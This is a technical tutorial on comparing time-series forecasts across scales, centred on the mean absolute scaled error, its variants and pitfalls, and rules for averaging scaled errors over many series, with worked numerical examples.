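# Comparing time-series forecasts across different scales: scaled error, directional accuracy, dynamic time warping and median absolute deviation

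## What a forecast comparison compares, and why raw errors do not suffice

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a town's daily electricity use, the monthly sales of a spare part or the closing price of a share. A forecasting method uses the values up to some moment to estimate later ones. People choosing between methods usually test them on many series at once, then have to summarize thousands of errors in different units, such as kilowatt-hours, crates and dollars, in a few numbers. Forecasters have proposed dozens of ways to do that, including the mean absolute scaled error, directional accuracy, the dynamic time warping distance and the median absolute deviation. These four measure different properties of a forecast, so they can rank the same forecasts differently.

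### Origins, horizons and errors

The forecast origin is the last time point whose value the forecaster knows. The horizon is the number of steps the forecast extends past the origin. If a monthly series runs to June and someone forecasts it through December, the origin is June and the horizon is six. The values up to the origin are the training data, and the tester holds back the later values to check the forecast.

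A test from a single origin yields only one forecast for each step of the horizon, and the result can depend on whatever happened in that period, such as a recession or a hot summer. Many testers therefore move the origin forward and repeat the test over several periods. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) call this a rolling origin in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, a tutorial for machine-learning researchers.

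The forecast error at time $t$ is the actual value minus the forecast, $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$, so a forecast that is too low has a positive error. Plenty of practitioners subtract the other way round, because they like an over-forecast to show up as a plus. Either will do as long as everybody in the room uses the same one. Two averages of these errors are standard:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |y_t - \hat{y}_t|, \qquad \mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2 .$$

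The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, in the units of the data. Some books abbreviate it MAD, for "mean absolute deviation", which is easily confused with the median absolute deviation because the initials are the same. The mean squared error (MSE) is in squared units, such as squared dollars, and gives much more weight to large errors. *Error measures*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, gives an example in which sales alternate between 10 and 12 for ten months and the forecast is always 11. Every error has size 1, so the MAE and MSE both equal 1. If a single month's sales change from 10 to 20, the MAE rises to 1.8 and the MSE to 9. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the MSE, so it is in the original units but still emphasizes large errors.

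An MAE of 10 means little without a baseline, and the usual baseline is a forecast that takes no skill to make. The naive forecast repeats the last observed value at every future step. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the previous season, $m$ steps earlier. For monthly data with a yearly pattern, $m$ is 12, so the forecast for each January is the previous January's value.

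Naive forecasts are harder to beat than they look. *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of the same textbook, cites a 2014 study by S. Morlidge which found that half of the forecasts at several businesses were no better than the naive one. No method can be expected to beat the naive forecast on a random walk, a series whose every change is pure chance, and exchange rates are close to random walks. The 2021 paper introducing Autoformer, a neural network for long-range forecasting, reported results on daily exchange rates up to 720 days ahead but did not compare them with a naive forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues did, and the naive forecast had an MAE of 0.694 at 720 days, against the 0.941 reported for Autoformer. It also had a lower error at the three shorter horizons.

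### Averaging over series

The MAE serves well enough for ranking methods on one series, but averaging it across series with different units makes the ranking depend on those units. Suppose a town forecasts its daily electricity use, around 2,000 megawatt-hours, and the number of bicycles people hire from its docks, around 40 a day. Method A has an MAE of 100 megawatt-hours and 4 bicycles, and method B has an MAE of 90 megawatt-hours and 12 bicycles. The averages are 52 for A and 51 for B, so B ranks first, although its error is only 10% lower on electricity and three times as large on bicycles. If the town records electricity in gigawatt-hours instead, the averages become 2.05 for A and about 6.05 for B, so A ranks first even though the forecasts are the same.

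Errors in the same unit can sensibly be added, unlike megawatt-hours and bicycles, but series with larger values still tend to dominate the average. If one shop sells a hundred times as much as another, its errors will tend to be far larger too, so the average mostly reflects the big shop's errors. Squaring makes this much worse, since errors a hundred times as large count ten thousand times as much.

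This happened in the M-competition, which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published in 1982 and which compared forecasting methods on 1,001 series. Arnold Zellner later argued that a Bayesian method had been the most accurate because its RMSE was lowest. Chris Chatfield reanalyzed the data in 1988 and found that five of the series dominated the RMSE rankings and the other 996 hardly mattered. Armstrong and Collopy (1992) recount this in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, where they also measured how unstable such rankings are. They split 191 annual and quarterly series from the competition into subsamples of about 18 to 21 series each, ranked up to 13 methods within each subsample, and checked whether the rankings agreed. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the RMSE rankings agreed at 0.20 on average. For quarterly forecasts eight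 steps ahead the figure was −0.13, so a method's rank in one subsample was no useful guide to its rank in another. Rankings by percentage error reached 0.50, and rankings by how often a method beat the naive forecast reached 0.70. The small subsamples make these correlations noisy, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to chance alone.

Raw errors are suitable when larger series should count for more, a case that Hewamalage and colleagues allow for. For example, a retailer who wants to know the total value of unsold stock should add up dollars, which gives big products more weight. Using raw errors is a mistake when this weighting by size is unintended.

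### Percentage errors

Dividing each error by the actual value gives a percentage error, which is scale-free, meaning that it stays the same when the series and its forecasts are both multiplied by the same positive number. Percentage errors are useful only when zero means "none" of the quantity, as it does for sales but not for temperatures in Celsius. A forecast of 22 °C for a day that reaches 20 °C is off by 10%, but the same forecast in Fahrenheit, 71.6 °F against 68 °F, is off by 5.3%.

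The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each absolute error by the actual value at that step and averages the results. A single actual value of zero makes it infinite, and a small one does nearly as much damage: a forecast of 3 against an actual value of 0.1 is an error of 2,900%. Zeros are common. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, ran into them both in Disney's monthly stock returns and in the sales of a lubricant. The MAPE is also lopsided. A forecast of 150 for an actual value of 100 is 50% off, while a forecast of 100 for an actual value of 150 is 33% off. For sales, a forecast that is too low can never miss by more than 100%, and one that is too high can miss by any amount. So low forecasts tend to come out ahead. For the rolls of a fair die, always forecasting the true average of 3.5 gives an expected MAPE of 71%, and always forecasting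 2 gives 52%. (Hyndman and Koehler's paper had the direction of this bias backwards. Rob Hyndman owned up to it in *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, and guessed that they had been thinking of a forecast that is too high as a positive error.)

The symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) divides by the average of the forecast and the actual value instead. Swapping the two leaves the score unchanged, but forecasts that miss by the same amount in opposite directions score differently: against an actual value of 10, a forecast of 9 scores 10.5% and a forecast of 11 scores 9.5%. When the actual value is zero, any forecast above zero scores 200%, whether it was 1 or 1,000. Hyndman traced several definitions of sMAPE through the literature. Under the one in the paper on the M3 competition of 2000, a forecast of 1 for an actual value of −3 has an "absolute" error of −400%. Taking absolute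 values in the denominator removes the minus sign, but then every forecast with the wrong sign scores 200%. Hyndman could not reproduce the published M3 results with any definition. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, reviews these properties and concludes that the measure is either unnecessary or dangerous and that nobody should use it.

The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) is the total absolute error divided by the total of the actual values. If actual sales are 1 and 99 and the forecasts are 2 and 99, the MAPE is 50% and the WAPE is 1%. Zeros cause no problem unless every actual value is zero, which is one reason delivery platforms like the WAPE, according to *Cross-Temporal Forecast Reconciliation at Digital Platforms with Machine Learning* (2024). The same paper notes that the WAPE assumes a stable mean, which a series with a strong trend lacks.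 *Scaling-aware rating of Poisson-limited demand forecasts* (2022) points out that the WAPE of count forecasts still depends on scale. If customers arrive at random and independently, and the forecaster knows the true average exactly, the WAPE is about 74% for a product that sells one unit a day and about 8% for one that sells a hundred. The slow product looks badly forecast even though nobody could have done better. Dividing the total error of all series by their total volume lets the large series dominate again, while averaging the WAPE of each series gives a different number. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting drug sales, calls for both kinds of summary for this reason.

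Hyndman and Koehler proposed dividing forecast errors by the naive forecast's average error on the training data instead of by the actual values. This is the idea behind the mean absolute scaled error.

### Three forecasts of six values

We can work through all four measures by hand on a small example. The training values are 8, 10, 8, 10, 12, 10. The next six values, 12, 14, 20, 14, 12, 10, rise to a peak and fall back. The table gives three forecasts of those six values, with the error (actual minus forecast) under each.

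| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual value | 12 | 14 | 20 | 14 | 12 | 10 | |
| Flat forecast | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | |
| Error of flat | −1 | 1 | 7 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 2.33 |
| Late forecast | 10 | 12 | 14 | 20 | 14 | 12 | |
| Error of late | 2 | 2 | 6 | −6 | −2 | −2 | 3.33 |
| High forecast | 16 | 18 | 24 | 18 | 16 | 14 | |
| Error of high | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 4.00 |

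The late forecast is what a naive forecaster produces when the forecast origin moves forward at every step, so each value is the actual value from the step before. Such a forecast looks better on a chart than it is because, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out, viewers notice the short horizontal gap between the two curves, while the error is the vertical gap. The high forecast has the right shape at the right time but is 4 too high throughout. Subtracting 4 would make it perfect, yet it has the worst MAE of the three. The flat forecast has the best MAE, even though it contains no peak.

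Which forecast is better depends on its use. Someone ordering stock has to weigh the cost of a shortage against the cost of a leftover, and the flat forecast leaves the shelf 7 units short at the peak. A trader may need to know only whether the next value is higher or lower. Someone planning staff around the peak needs to know when it will come and how large it will be, and may find a forecast that is one step late either a nuisance or useless, depending on how easily the shifts can move. The MAE does not settle any of these choices. A better error score also does not guarantee a better decision. A 2025 study of three Belgian food companies by Joost van der Haar, Yves Sagaert and Robert Boute, published in the practitioner journal Foresight, found that better forecasts did not necessarily lead to better inventory decisions.

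The mean absolute scaled error measures the size of the errors, and directional accuracy measures the share of rises and falls that a forecast predicts correctly. The dynamic time warping distance measures the mismatch that remains after stretching time to align the curves, and the median absolute deviation measures the spread of the errors around their median. Only the mean absolute scaled error and directional accuracy are scale-free without further normalization. The other two, like the MAE, are larger for series with larger values.

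## Computing the mean absolute scaled error

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is the MAE of a forecast divided by the MAE of the naive forecast on the training data. Both averages are in the units of the series, so the units cancel and the result is scale-free. With training values $y_1$ to $y_T$ and a season of $m$ steps, the formula is

$$\mathrm{MASE} = \frac{\mathrm{MAE}}{Q}, \qquad Q = \frac{|y_{m+1} - y_1| + |y_{m+2} - y_2| + \cdots + |y_T - y_{T-m}|}{T-m} .$$

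The numerator is the MAE over the forecast horizon. The denominator $Q$, or scale, is the mean absolute difference between training values $m$ steps apart, and $T-m$ is the number of such pairs. For non-seasonal data, $m$ is 1, so the scale is the mean absolute change from one value to the next. This equals the MAE of one-step naive forecasts on the training data.

In the running example, the training values are 8, 10, 8, 10, 12 and 10. Consecutive values always differ by 2, so the scale, which is the mean of the five absolute changes, is 10/5 = 2. Dividing the three MAEs by 2 gives a MASE of 2.33/2 = 1.17 for the flat forecast, 3.33/2 = 1.67 for the late one and 4.00/2 = 2.00 for the high one.

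The three forecasts keep the order they had under the MAE, because on a single series the same number divides every method's error. Scaling helps when comparing methods across several series. Suppose the town's electricity use typically changes by 200 megawatt-hours from one day to the next, and its bicycle hires by 8. Method A, with MAEs of 100 megawatt-hours and 4 bicycles, scores 0.5 on both series. Method B, with 90 and 12, scores 0.45 and 1.5. These scores stay the same if the town switches to gigawatt-hours. Unlike percentage errors, they also stay the same when the zero point changes, as it does between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

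### Why Hyndman and Koehler proposed it

By 2006 forecasters already had scale-free alternatives to percentage errors, including the relative error, which divides each forecast error by the naive forecast's error at the same step. Armstrong and Collopy had recommended summarizing relative errors by their median or geometric mean. But whenever two successive values are equal, the naive forecast's error is zero, so the relative error is infinite, or undefined if the tested method's error is also zero.

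In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler showed that this problem is common. They ran four simple methods on three real series: the average of all past values, the naive forecast, simple exponential smoothing (an average that gives recent values more weight) and Holt's method (exponential smoothing with a trend). Two of the series, the Disney returns and the lubricant sales, contain zeros, so percentage errors divide by zero. The third, series N0472 from the M3 competition, has only positive values, but some occur twice in a row. The naive forecast's error is then zero, so relative errors divide by zero. Infinite and undefined entries appear throughout their tables, and of the measures they listed, only the MASE was usable on these series. Values close to zero also cause problems. Relative errors have an infinite variance and no defined mean, so one or two steps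 can determine the average of a whole test.

Hyndman and Koehler also objected to measures that never become infinite. Ranking the methods, or counting how often each one beats a baseline, does not show how large the errors are, and a rank also depends on how many methods are compared. The ratio of two methods' MAEs over the same test period requires several forecasts of one series.

The MASE avoids division by zero by averaging the naive errors before dividing. A repeated value lowers the scale a little, and the scale reaches zero only if every training value equals the one $m$ steps before it. Hyndman and Koehler considered the MASE the best available measure and proposed that scaled errors become the standard. Many benchmark builders have followed this suggestion. *fev-bench* (2025), a collection of 100 forecasting tasks, uses the MASE for all its single-value forecasts.

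### What a score of 1 means

Many people take a MASE above 1 to mean "worse than the naive forecast". SAP's *Expected MASE*, a help page for business software, and *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a research paper on a type of neural network, both include this interpretation. According to *Forecast Accuracy*, the guide to the yohou forecasting library, a model that scores 0.8 beats the seasonal naive forecast by 20%.

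The naive forecast scores exactly 1 only on the training data, one step ahead, so a score above 1 on the test period doesn't necessarily mean a forecast is worse than naive. In the running example, a naive forecaster at the forecast origin repeats the last value, 10, for all six steps. The errors are 2, 4, 10, 4, 2 and 0, so the MAE is 22/6 = 3.67 and the MASE is 1.83. The flat forecast scores 1.17, so its error is 36% smaller than the naive one. The late forecast also beats the naive one, though it gets a fresh value at every step. Only the high forecast is worse than naive, although all three score above 1.

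A good forecast can have a MASE above 1, partly because the scale is an average one-step error while the forecast runs several steps ahead, and a series usually drifts further over several steps than over one. On a random walk with normally distributed changes, the naive forecast's expected absolute error $h$ steps ahead is $\sqrt{h}$ times its one-step value. Averaged over the horizon, this gives an expected MASE of about 1.8 for six steps, 2.4 for twelve and 2.9 for eighteen. No method can be expected to beat the naive forecast on a random walk, so 2.4 is the best score to expect over twelve steps. *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?* (2026) also notes that over long horizons the MASE tends to exceed 1 even for a model that predicts well.

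The other reason is that the values can change more per step in the test period than in the training period. The late forecast isolates this effect because it is a one-step naive forecast, the same kind that defines the scale. It still scores 1.67, because the test values move by 3.33 per step on average, compared with 2 in the training data.

When Hyndman and Koehler applied the MASE to the M3 competition's series, they correctly took a value of 2 to mean that the errors were, on average, about twice as large as the naive method's one-step errors on the training data. That value does not by itself show whether another forecast did better.

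Misreading MASE can make respectable results look like failures. *The Complexity Router* (Soni, Guduguntla and Das, 2026) describes a system that decides which series warrant a time-series foundation model, a network trained on many series that forecasts new ones without being fitted to them. The paper equates a MASE of 1.0 with the seasonal naive baseline. Two such models scored 2.17 and 2.57 on eight daily exchange rates, forecast 96 days ahead and scaled by seven-day changes. Those scores look very poor if 1.0 is the baseline, but if exchange rates were exact random walks, the plain naive forecast would have an expected score of about 2.5. With eight series and one forecast origin for each, the two models are probably close to the naive forecast, one a little better and one a little worse.

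The common reading is nearly right when $m$ is the real season and the horizon is no longer than one season, because the seasonal naive forecast and the scale then both compare values exactly $m$ steps apart. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) compares TimesFM-3, a foundation model Google released in August 2026, with classical statistical methods over a horizon of 12 steps. It uses 7,200 series simulated from nine known processes, so any real season is known. On a process with a 12-step season, the seasonal naive forecast had an average MASE between 1.005 and 1.053, depending on the length of the history. On another seasonal process with only 24 past values, its MASE was 1.14.

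The simplest protection is to score the naive forecast on the same test period and report its MASE beside the others. Dividing another forecast's MASE by the naive forecast's MASE compares the two directly, because the scaling factor cancels. For the flat forecast, the ratio is 1.17/1.83 = 0.64.

### Choices that change the number

Two people can score the same forecasts and report quite different values if they choose different seasonal periods or compute the scale from different stretches of data. The table shows four versions of the error for the running example. The third row assumes that the record also contained six earlier values, all equal to 8.

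| Denominator | Scale | Flat | Late | High | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, $m = 1$ | 2.00 | 1.17 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 1.83 |
| Training data, $m = 2$ | 1.00 | 2.33 | 3.33 | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Longer training data, $m = 1$ | 0.91 | 2.57 | 3.67 | 4.40 | 4.03 |
| Test data, $m = 1$ | 3.60 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 1.11 | 1.02 |

Someone who saw 8, 10, 8, 10 at the start of the training data might suspect an alternating pattern and set the seasonal period $m$ to 2. The changes over two steps are 0, 0, 4 and 0, so the scale halves and every score doubles.

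Published results also differ in their choice of $m$. The organizers of the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 series, used an $m$ of 12 for monthly data, 4 for quarterly, 24 for hourly and 1 for yearly, weekly and daily data. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) entered the competition but mention in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* that they learned these values only after it had ended. Soni and colleagues scaled the competition's daily series by seven-day changes instead, and they warn that their values are not comparable with the competition's. *Hopformer* (2026), a paper on a forecasting network, also uses a lag of 7 for daily data. On a random walk, changes over seven days are about $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$ times as large as changes over one day. If the daily series behaved like random walks, the score of 1.21 that Soni and colleagues report for Chronos, one of the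 foundation models, would correspond to about 3.2 under the competition's rule. This conversion is rough because the series are not exact random walks, but a table that mixed the two kinds of score would show a large improvement that came only from the choice of $m$.

The right season length is not always obvious, even with well-known data. Hourly road traffic repeats both daily and weekly. Soni and colleagues use a season of 168 hours when their system examines a traffic series, but 24 hours for the MASE. A 24-hour lag compares Saturday's traffic with Friday's, which probably makes the scale larger and the scores lower than a weekly lag would.

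The scale can be computed from the whole training record or only from the context window, the recent values that a model receives as input. *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?* uses the one-step changes inside the window. Soni and colleagues use the full history, at least 93 values for the M4 daily series, although their foundation models receive only the last 30. In the table, the flat forecast scores 1.17 when the scale uses only the last six values and 2.57 when it also includes six earlier values that change little from one step to the next.

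When models have windows of different lengths, dividing each model's errors by the scale of its own window gives the models different denominators. The MASE can then rank them differently from the MAE, even on a single series. Computing the scale from the same window for all models avoids this.

The scale can also change with a rolling origin, since the training data grow as the origin moves. In the running example, moving the origin three steps forward adds the jump from 14 to 20 to the training data and raises the scale from 2 to 2.5. An error of 4 then gives a scaled error of 1.6 instead of 2. *Hopformer* keeps one fixed scale per series, so that an error counts the same from every origin.

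**Training or test data.** Some software computes the scale from the test data. The R package yardstick, part of the tidymodels collection of packages for statistical modelling, does so by default, with $m = 1$. According to its documentation, this is because the function receives only the actual values and the forecasts, not the training data. A user who wants the original measure has to compute the training MAE separately and pass it in. The R function described in Metrics' *Mean Absolute Scaled Error* has no such option because it takes only the actual values, the forecasts and the number of steps to look back.

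When the scale is computed from the test data, the example's scores fall to 0.65, 0.93 and 1.11. The late forecast is the one-step naive forecast, but it scores 0.93 instead of 1 because the scale leaves out the first test step, which has no predecessor within the test data. The change at that step was small, so leaving it out makes the scale larger than the forecast's mean absolute error.

A test period is also often too short to compute the scale from. Hallam's code for yardstick (*Mean absolute scaled error*) stops with an error unless the test data have more than $m$ values. With $m = 12$, a twelve-month test period therefore gives no score, and with thirteen months the scale would be computed from a single difference.

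The order of the rows also matters, because the scale is computed from differences between neighbouring values. The yardstick documentation illustrates the function with solubility predictions, which are not a time series. The MASE is 3.56 on the data as stored, but averages 0.24 over ten random samples of 100 rows. This is probably because the stored rows are roughly sorted, so neighbouring values are similar and the scale is small, while random sampling puts dissimilar values next to each other. The first score is about fifteen times the second, although the quality of the predictions is nearly the same in both calculations.

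A reported MASE is therefore hard to interpret without its $m$, the data used to compute its scale and, for software, the default settings that applied. These choices do not change the ranking of methods on a single series, as long as every method shares the same scale. They do change the MASE values themselves and any average over many series, where the scale determines how much each series counts.

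### When the scale is too small, too noisy or out of date

If the history is constant, or repeats exactly from season to season, the scale is zero and the MASE has no finite value. Papers and software handle this case differently. *Hopformer* leaves the score undefined. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026), a study of how data preparation affects benchmark results, adds a small constant to the scale. If that constant were 0.00001, an average miss of 1 unit would score 100,000. The constant is also in the units of the data, so the measure is no longer perfectly scale-free. The aeon Python function *mean_absolute_scaled_error* likewise returns a very large number instead of infinity. Castle and colleagues set an infinite score to zero, which is the score of a perfect forecast. One such series could make a method's average much worse under one convention and better under another.

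When the history has no more than $m$ values, the scale is missing because there are no differences to average. The example code in *Forecasting Time Series*, from the manual of the machine-learning library AutoGluon, replaces a missing scale with 1. The average of scaled errors then includes that series' unscaled MAE, in its own units.

Nearly constant histories are more dangerous than constant ones because software will not flag them. Suppose a spare part sells 5 units every month for three years, except for one month with 6. Of the 35 monthly changes, 33 are zero and two have size 1, so the scale is 2/35, or about 0.057. A forecast that is off by one unit each month scores 17.5. *fev-bench* reports a check that none of its tasks has a near-zero scale, and other benchmarks would benefit from the same check.

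When the history is short, the scale is noisy because it averages few numbers. Ebrahim and colleagues measured this noise in 200 simulated series from the same seasonal process. Each had 24 values and a 12-step season, so its scale averaged 12 seasonal differences. The scale's coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.33. Compared with a series of average scale, a forecast with the same MAE would score about 1.5 times as high when the scale is one standard deviation below average, and about 0.75 times as high when it is one standard deviation above. With 200 values per series, the coefficient fell to 0.09.

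More data did not always help. On the second seasonal process, in which the level, trend and seasonal pattern all drift, the coefficient stayed between 0.34 and 0.44 at every length, probably because year-on-year changes remain large or small for long stretches when the trend drifts. Scales with so few terms also occur in real data. The shortest yearly series in the M4 competition has 13 training values and the shortest quarterly one has 16, which leaves 12 differences in both cases.

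Ebrahim and colleagues therefore based their tests on comparisons between methods on the same series, where the noise in the scale largely cancels. They also expressed each method's average MASE as a multiple of the best one for the same process and length, because one of the nine processes is hard for every method and its high scores would otherwise have dominated the worst cases. TimesFM-3's average was at most 1.31 times the best, while every classical method reached at least 2.2 times the best for some combination of process and length. The two automatic classical procedures did worst with 24-value histories. On data from a seasonal exponential smoothing process, automatic exponential smoothing scored 3.03, against 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast and 1.15 for TimesFM-3, because the software never selected a seasonal model from so little data. Classical methods did better with more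 history. With 48 or more values, automatic ARIMA, a standard family of statistical models, was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on the other seasonal process. These results hold for the simulated processes and a 12-step horizon. At 25 to 48 steps ahead, TimesFM-3 lost its advantage in the worst case.

A scale can also be precise but come from a period unlike the one being forecast. Suppose a shop's weekly sales vary by about 2 units until it moves to a busier street, where they vary by about 10. Every method's errors will be several times larger after the move, but the scale will still be near 2, so scores of 5 or more are weak evidence of the forecasters' skill. A level shift inside the training data has the opposite effect. If the level of a monthly series jumps by 50 halfway through 24 months of history, all 12 year-on-year differences contain the jump, so the scale is about 50 and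 almost any later forecast looks excellent. With $m = 1$, the jump affects only one of 23 differences and adds about 2 to the scale.

Steady growth has a similar but slower effect. Castle and colleagues worked out the expected MASE of a one-step naive forecast under three assumptions about the data. If the values vary around a fixed level, or if the changes do, the expected MASE is about 1. If instead the percentage growth is stable, recent changes are much larger than early ones, and the expected MASE rises with the length of the history because the scale averages in the small early changes. By their approximation, the naive forecast for a series that grows by about 5% a year scores 1.6 after 20 years of history and 3.2 after 60, though the forecast has not become worse. Series with stable percentage growth are common. Using a rule that somewhat favours logarithms, Castle and colleagues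 found that only about 3% of M4's yearly series were better modelled in their original units, where growth is an amount and not a percentage. A shorter window for the scale would reduce the problem but make the scale noisier.

### The root mean squared scaled error

The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) is the counterpart of the MASE with squared errors:

$$\mathrm{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{Q_2}}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{(y_{m+1} - y_1)^2 + (y_{m+2} - y_2)^2 + \cdots + (y_T - y_{T-m})^2}{T-m} .$$

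In the running example every training change is 2, so $Q_2$ is 4. The squared errors of the flat forecast add up to 62, which gives an MSE of 10.33 and an RMSSE of $\sqrt{10.33/4} = 1.61$. The late forecast scores 1.91, the high forecast 2.00 and the naive forecast 2.42. The flat forecast still comes first, but the late forecast is now only slightly ahead of the high one because squaring gives more weight to the late forecast's two misses of 6 around the peak. The naive forecast, which beat the high one under the MASE, drops to last because it misses the peak by 10.

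The RMSSE is the better choice when one large miss does more harm than several small ones, or when the forecast should estimate the mean. AutoGluon's manual recommends the RMSSE for estimating the mean and the MASE for estimating the median. A planner who adds up daily forecasts to order a month's stock needs means, because daily means add up to the monthly mean and medians generally don't add up this way. The two measures can rank methods differently on series with many zeros, where TimesFM-3 beat the general-purpose classical methods on MASE but lost to them on RMSSE at every length.

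Squaring also makes the scale more sensitive to outliers in the history. If the last of the five training changes had been 20 instead of 2, the scale of the MASE would have risen from 2 to 5.6, and the square root of the RMSSE's denominator from 2 to 9.1. A single outlier in the history can thus lower the RMSSE of later forecasts more than their MASE.

Implementations of the RMSSE also differ in when they take the square root. AutoGluon averages the squared, scaled errors over all series and then takes the root, while another scorer may take the root for each series and then average. For two series with scaled squared errors of 1 and 9, the first method gives $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ and the second gives 2.

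## Combining scaled errors over many series

Scaling makes errors comparable across series, but we must still choose how to average them into one number per method, and that choice can reverse a ranking.

Suppose method X has MASEs of 0.8, 0.9 and 30 on three series, and method Y has 1.0, 1.1 and 20. X's error is about a fifth smaller on the first two series. Y's error is a third smaller on the last one, where both methods do badly, perhaps because the series changed unusually little over the period used to compute the scale.

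### Six ways to average

Let $s_{ij}$ be the MASE of method $j$ on series $i$, with $N$ series in all. The arithmetic mean adds up a method's scores and divides by $N$, and the median is the middle score. The geometric mean of ratios compares method $j$ with a reference method $r$ on each series, multiplies the ratios together and takes the $N$th root:

$$G_{jr} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{s_{ij}}{s_{ir}}\right)^{1/N} .$$

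X's ratios to Y are 0.8, 0.818 and 1.5. Their product is 0.982, and the cube root of that is 0.994.

The average rank and the win rate use only the order of the methods on each series:

$$\mathrm{AvgRank}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{rank}_i(j), \qquad W_{jk} = \frac{\text{number of series on which } j \text{ beats } k}{N} .$$

Ties usually count as half a win. The skill score restates the geometric mean as a relative reduction in error, often with limits on the individual ratios:

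$$S_{jr} = 1 - \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{s_{ij}}{s_{ir}},\, a,\, b\right)\right)^{1/N} .$$

Clipping replaces any ratio below $a$ with $a$ and any ratio above $b$ with $b$. Limits of 0.01 and 100, for instance, would leave ordinary ratios unchanged.

| Rule | X | Y | Better | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.57 | 7.37 | Y | Which method has the smaller total scaled error? |
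| Median | 0.90 | 1.10 | X | Which method has the smaller error on a middling series? |
| Geometric mean of ratios to Y | 0.994 | 1 | X, barely | By what factor do the errors typically differ? |
| Average rank | 1.33 | 1.67 | X | Where does a method usually place among those tested? |
| Win rate | 67% | 33% | X | On what share of the series does one method beat the other? |
| Skill score against Y | 0.6% | 0% | X, barely | By how much does a method typically reduce the reference's error? |

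The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the third series, which supplies over 90% of each method's total. The median does not change with the size of that series' error, and the size of such errors would not affect it until they occurred in half the collection.

A milder case appears in *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, which ran the same network on 2,400 monthly series from thirty random starting points. One run had the worst mean MASE of the thirty, 0.907, but tied for tenth by median. A single series with a MASE of 60.4 caused this, while no other run had a maximum above 8.5. That score adds 0.025 to the run's mean, more than the whole spread in mean MASE among the other 29 runs.

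With the geometric mean, doubling the error on one series cancels halving it on another, and the ranking of methods does not depend on which one is the reference. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) uses the geometric mean for the second reason, citing a 1986 result by Fleming and Wallace. With the arithmetic mean of ratios, the ranking can change with the reference method. In the example, X's ratios to Y average 1.04, so X looks 4% worse than Y, but Y's ratios to X average 1.05, so Y looks 5% worse than X.

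Taking ratios series by series also cancels the scale, so the comparison no longer depends on the seasonal period or the length of the training window used for scaling.

Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a method with a perfect forecast on one series and poor forecasts on all the others gets a geometric mean of zero, the best possible score. Clipping the ratios at a lower limit reduces this problem, but not by much when there are few series. If a method has a ratio of 0 on one series and 2 on two others, a lower limit of 0.01 gives a geometric mean of 0.34, so the method still looks excellent. With 99 series at a ratio of 2 and one at the limit, the mean is 1.90, which describes the method's performance fairly.

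Skill scores are not symmetric, as *fev-bench* notes. If a method halves its rival's error, it has a skill of 50% against that rival, while the rival has a skill of −100% against the method. A negative skill means the method did worse than the reference. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) used skill over a forecast that repeats the last value to test how well models predict the effect of outside events, such as a change in the demand on a data center. Linear regression had a skill of 49% when the future event repeated a past one and −7% when the event went beyond anything in the history.

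### The case against the arithmetic mean

The best-known argument against averaging MASE arithmetically came out of the question of whether manual changes improve statistical forecasts of product demand. Company forecasters often make these changes to allow for something the calculation leaves out. Studies had disagreed about whether the changes help, and percentage errors were a poor way to settle the question because many products sell in small numbers.

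The MASE avoids division by small sales figures but has problems of its own. Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero (2010), in *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts*, showed that the MASE over many products equals an arithmetic average of relative MAEs. If product $i$ has $n_i$ forecast errors and a scale $Q_i$, the MASE over all errors is

$$\mathrm{MASE} = \frac{\sum_i n_i r_i}{\sum_i n_i}, \qquad r_i = \frac{\mathrm{MAE}_i}{Q_i} .$$

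Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, identify two faults in taking the arithmetic mean of MAE ratios across series. First, the mean overrates the benchmark, whose error is the denominator. Suppose manual adjustments to a statistical forecast halve the error on one product and double it on another. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their mean is 1.25, so the adjustments appear to make forecasts 25% worse. If the adjusted forecast is the benchmark instead, the mean is again 1.25, and the statistical forecast appears 25% worse. This happens because a ratio can rise without limit but can fall only to zero. Second, a small benchmark MAE produces a huge ratio, which can dominate the mean.

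Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, therefore proposed a weighted geometric mean, the average relative MAE:

$$\mathrm{AvgRelMAE} = \left(\prod_i \left(\frac{\mathrm{MAE}_i}{\mathrm{MAE}_i^{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{n_i}\right)^{1/\sum_i n_i} .$$

Both MAEs are computed over the same test steps, so a value of 0.9 means the method's error is typically 10% smaller than the reference's. For the two products above, the result is exactly 1, whichever forecast is the reference. Like any ratio of MAEs, the measure needs several forecasts per series.

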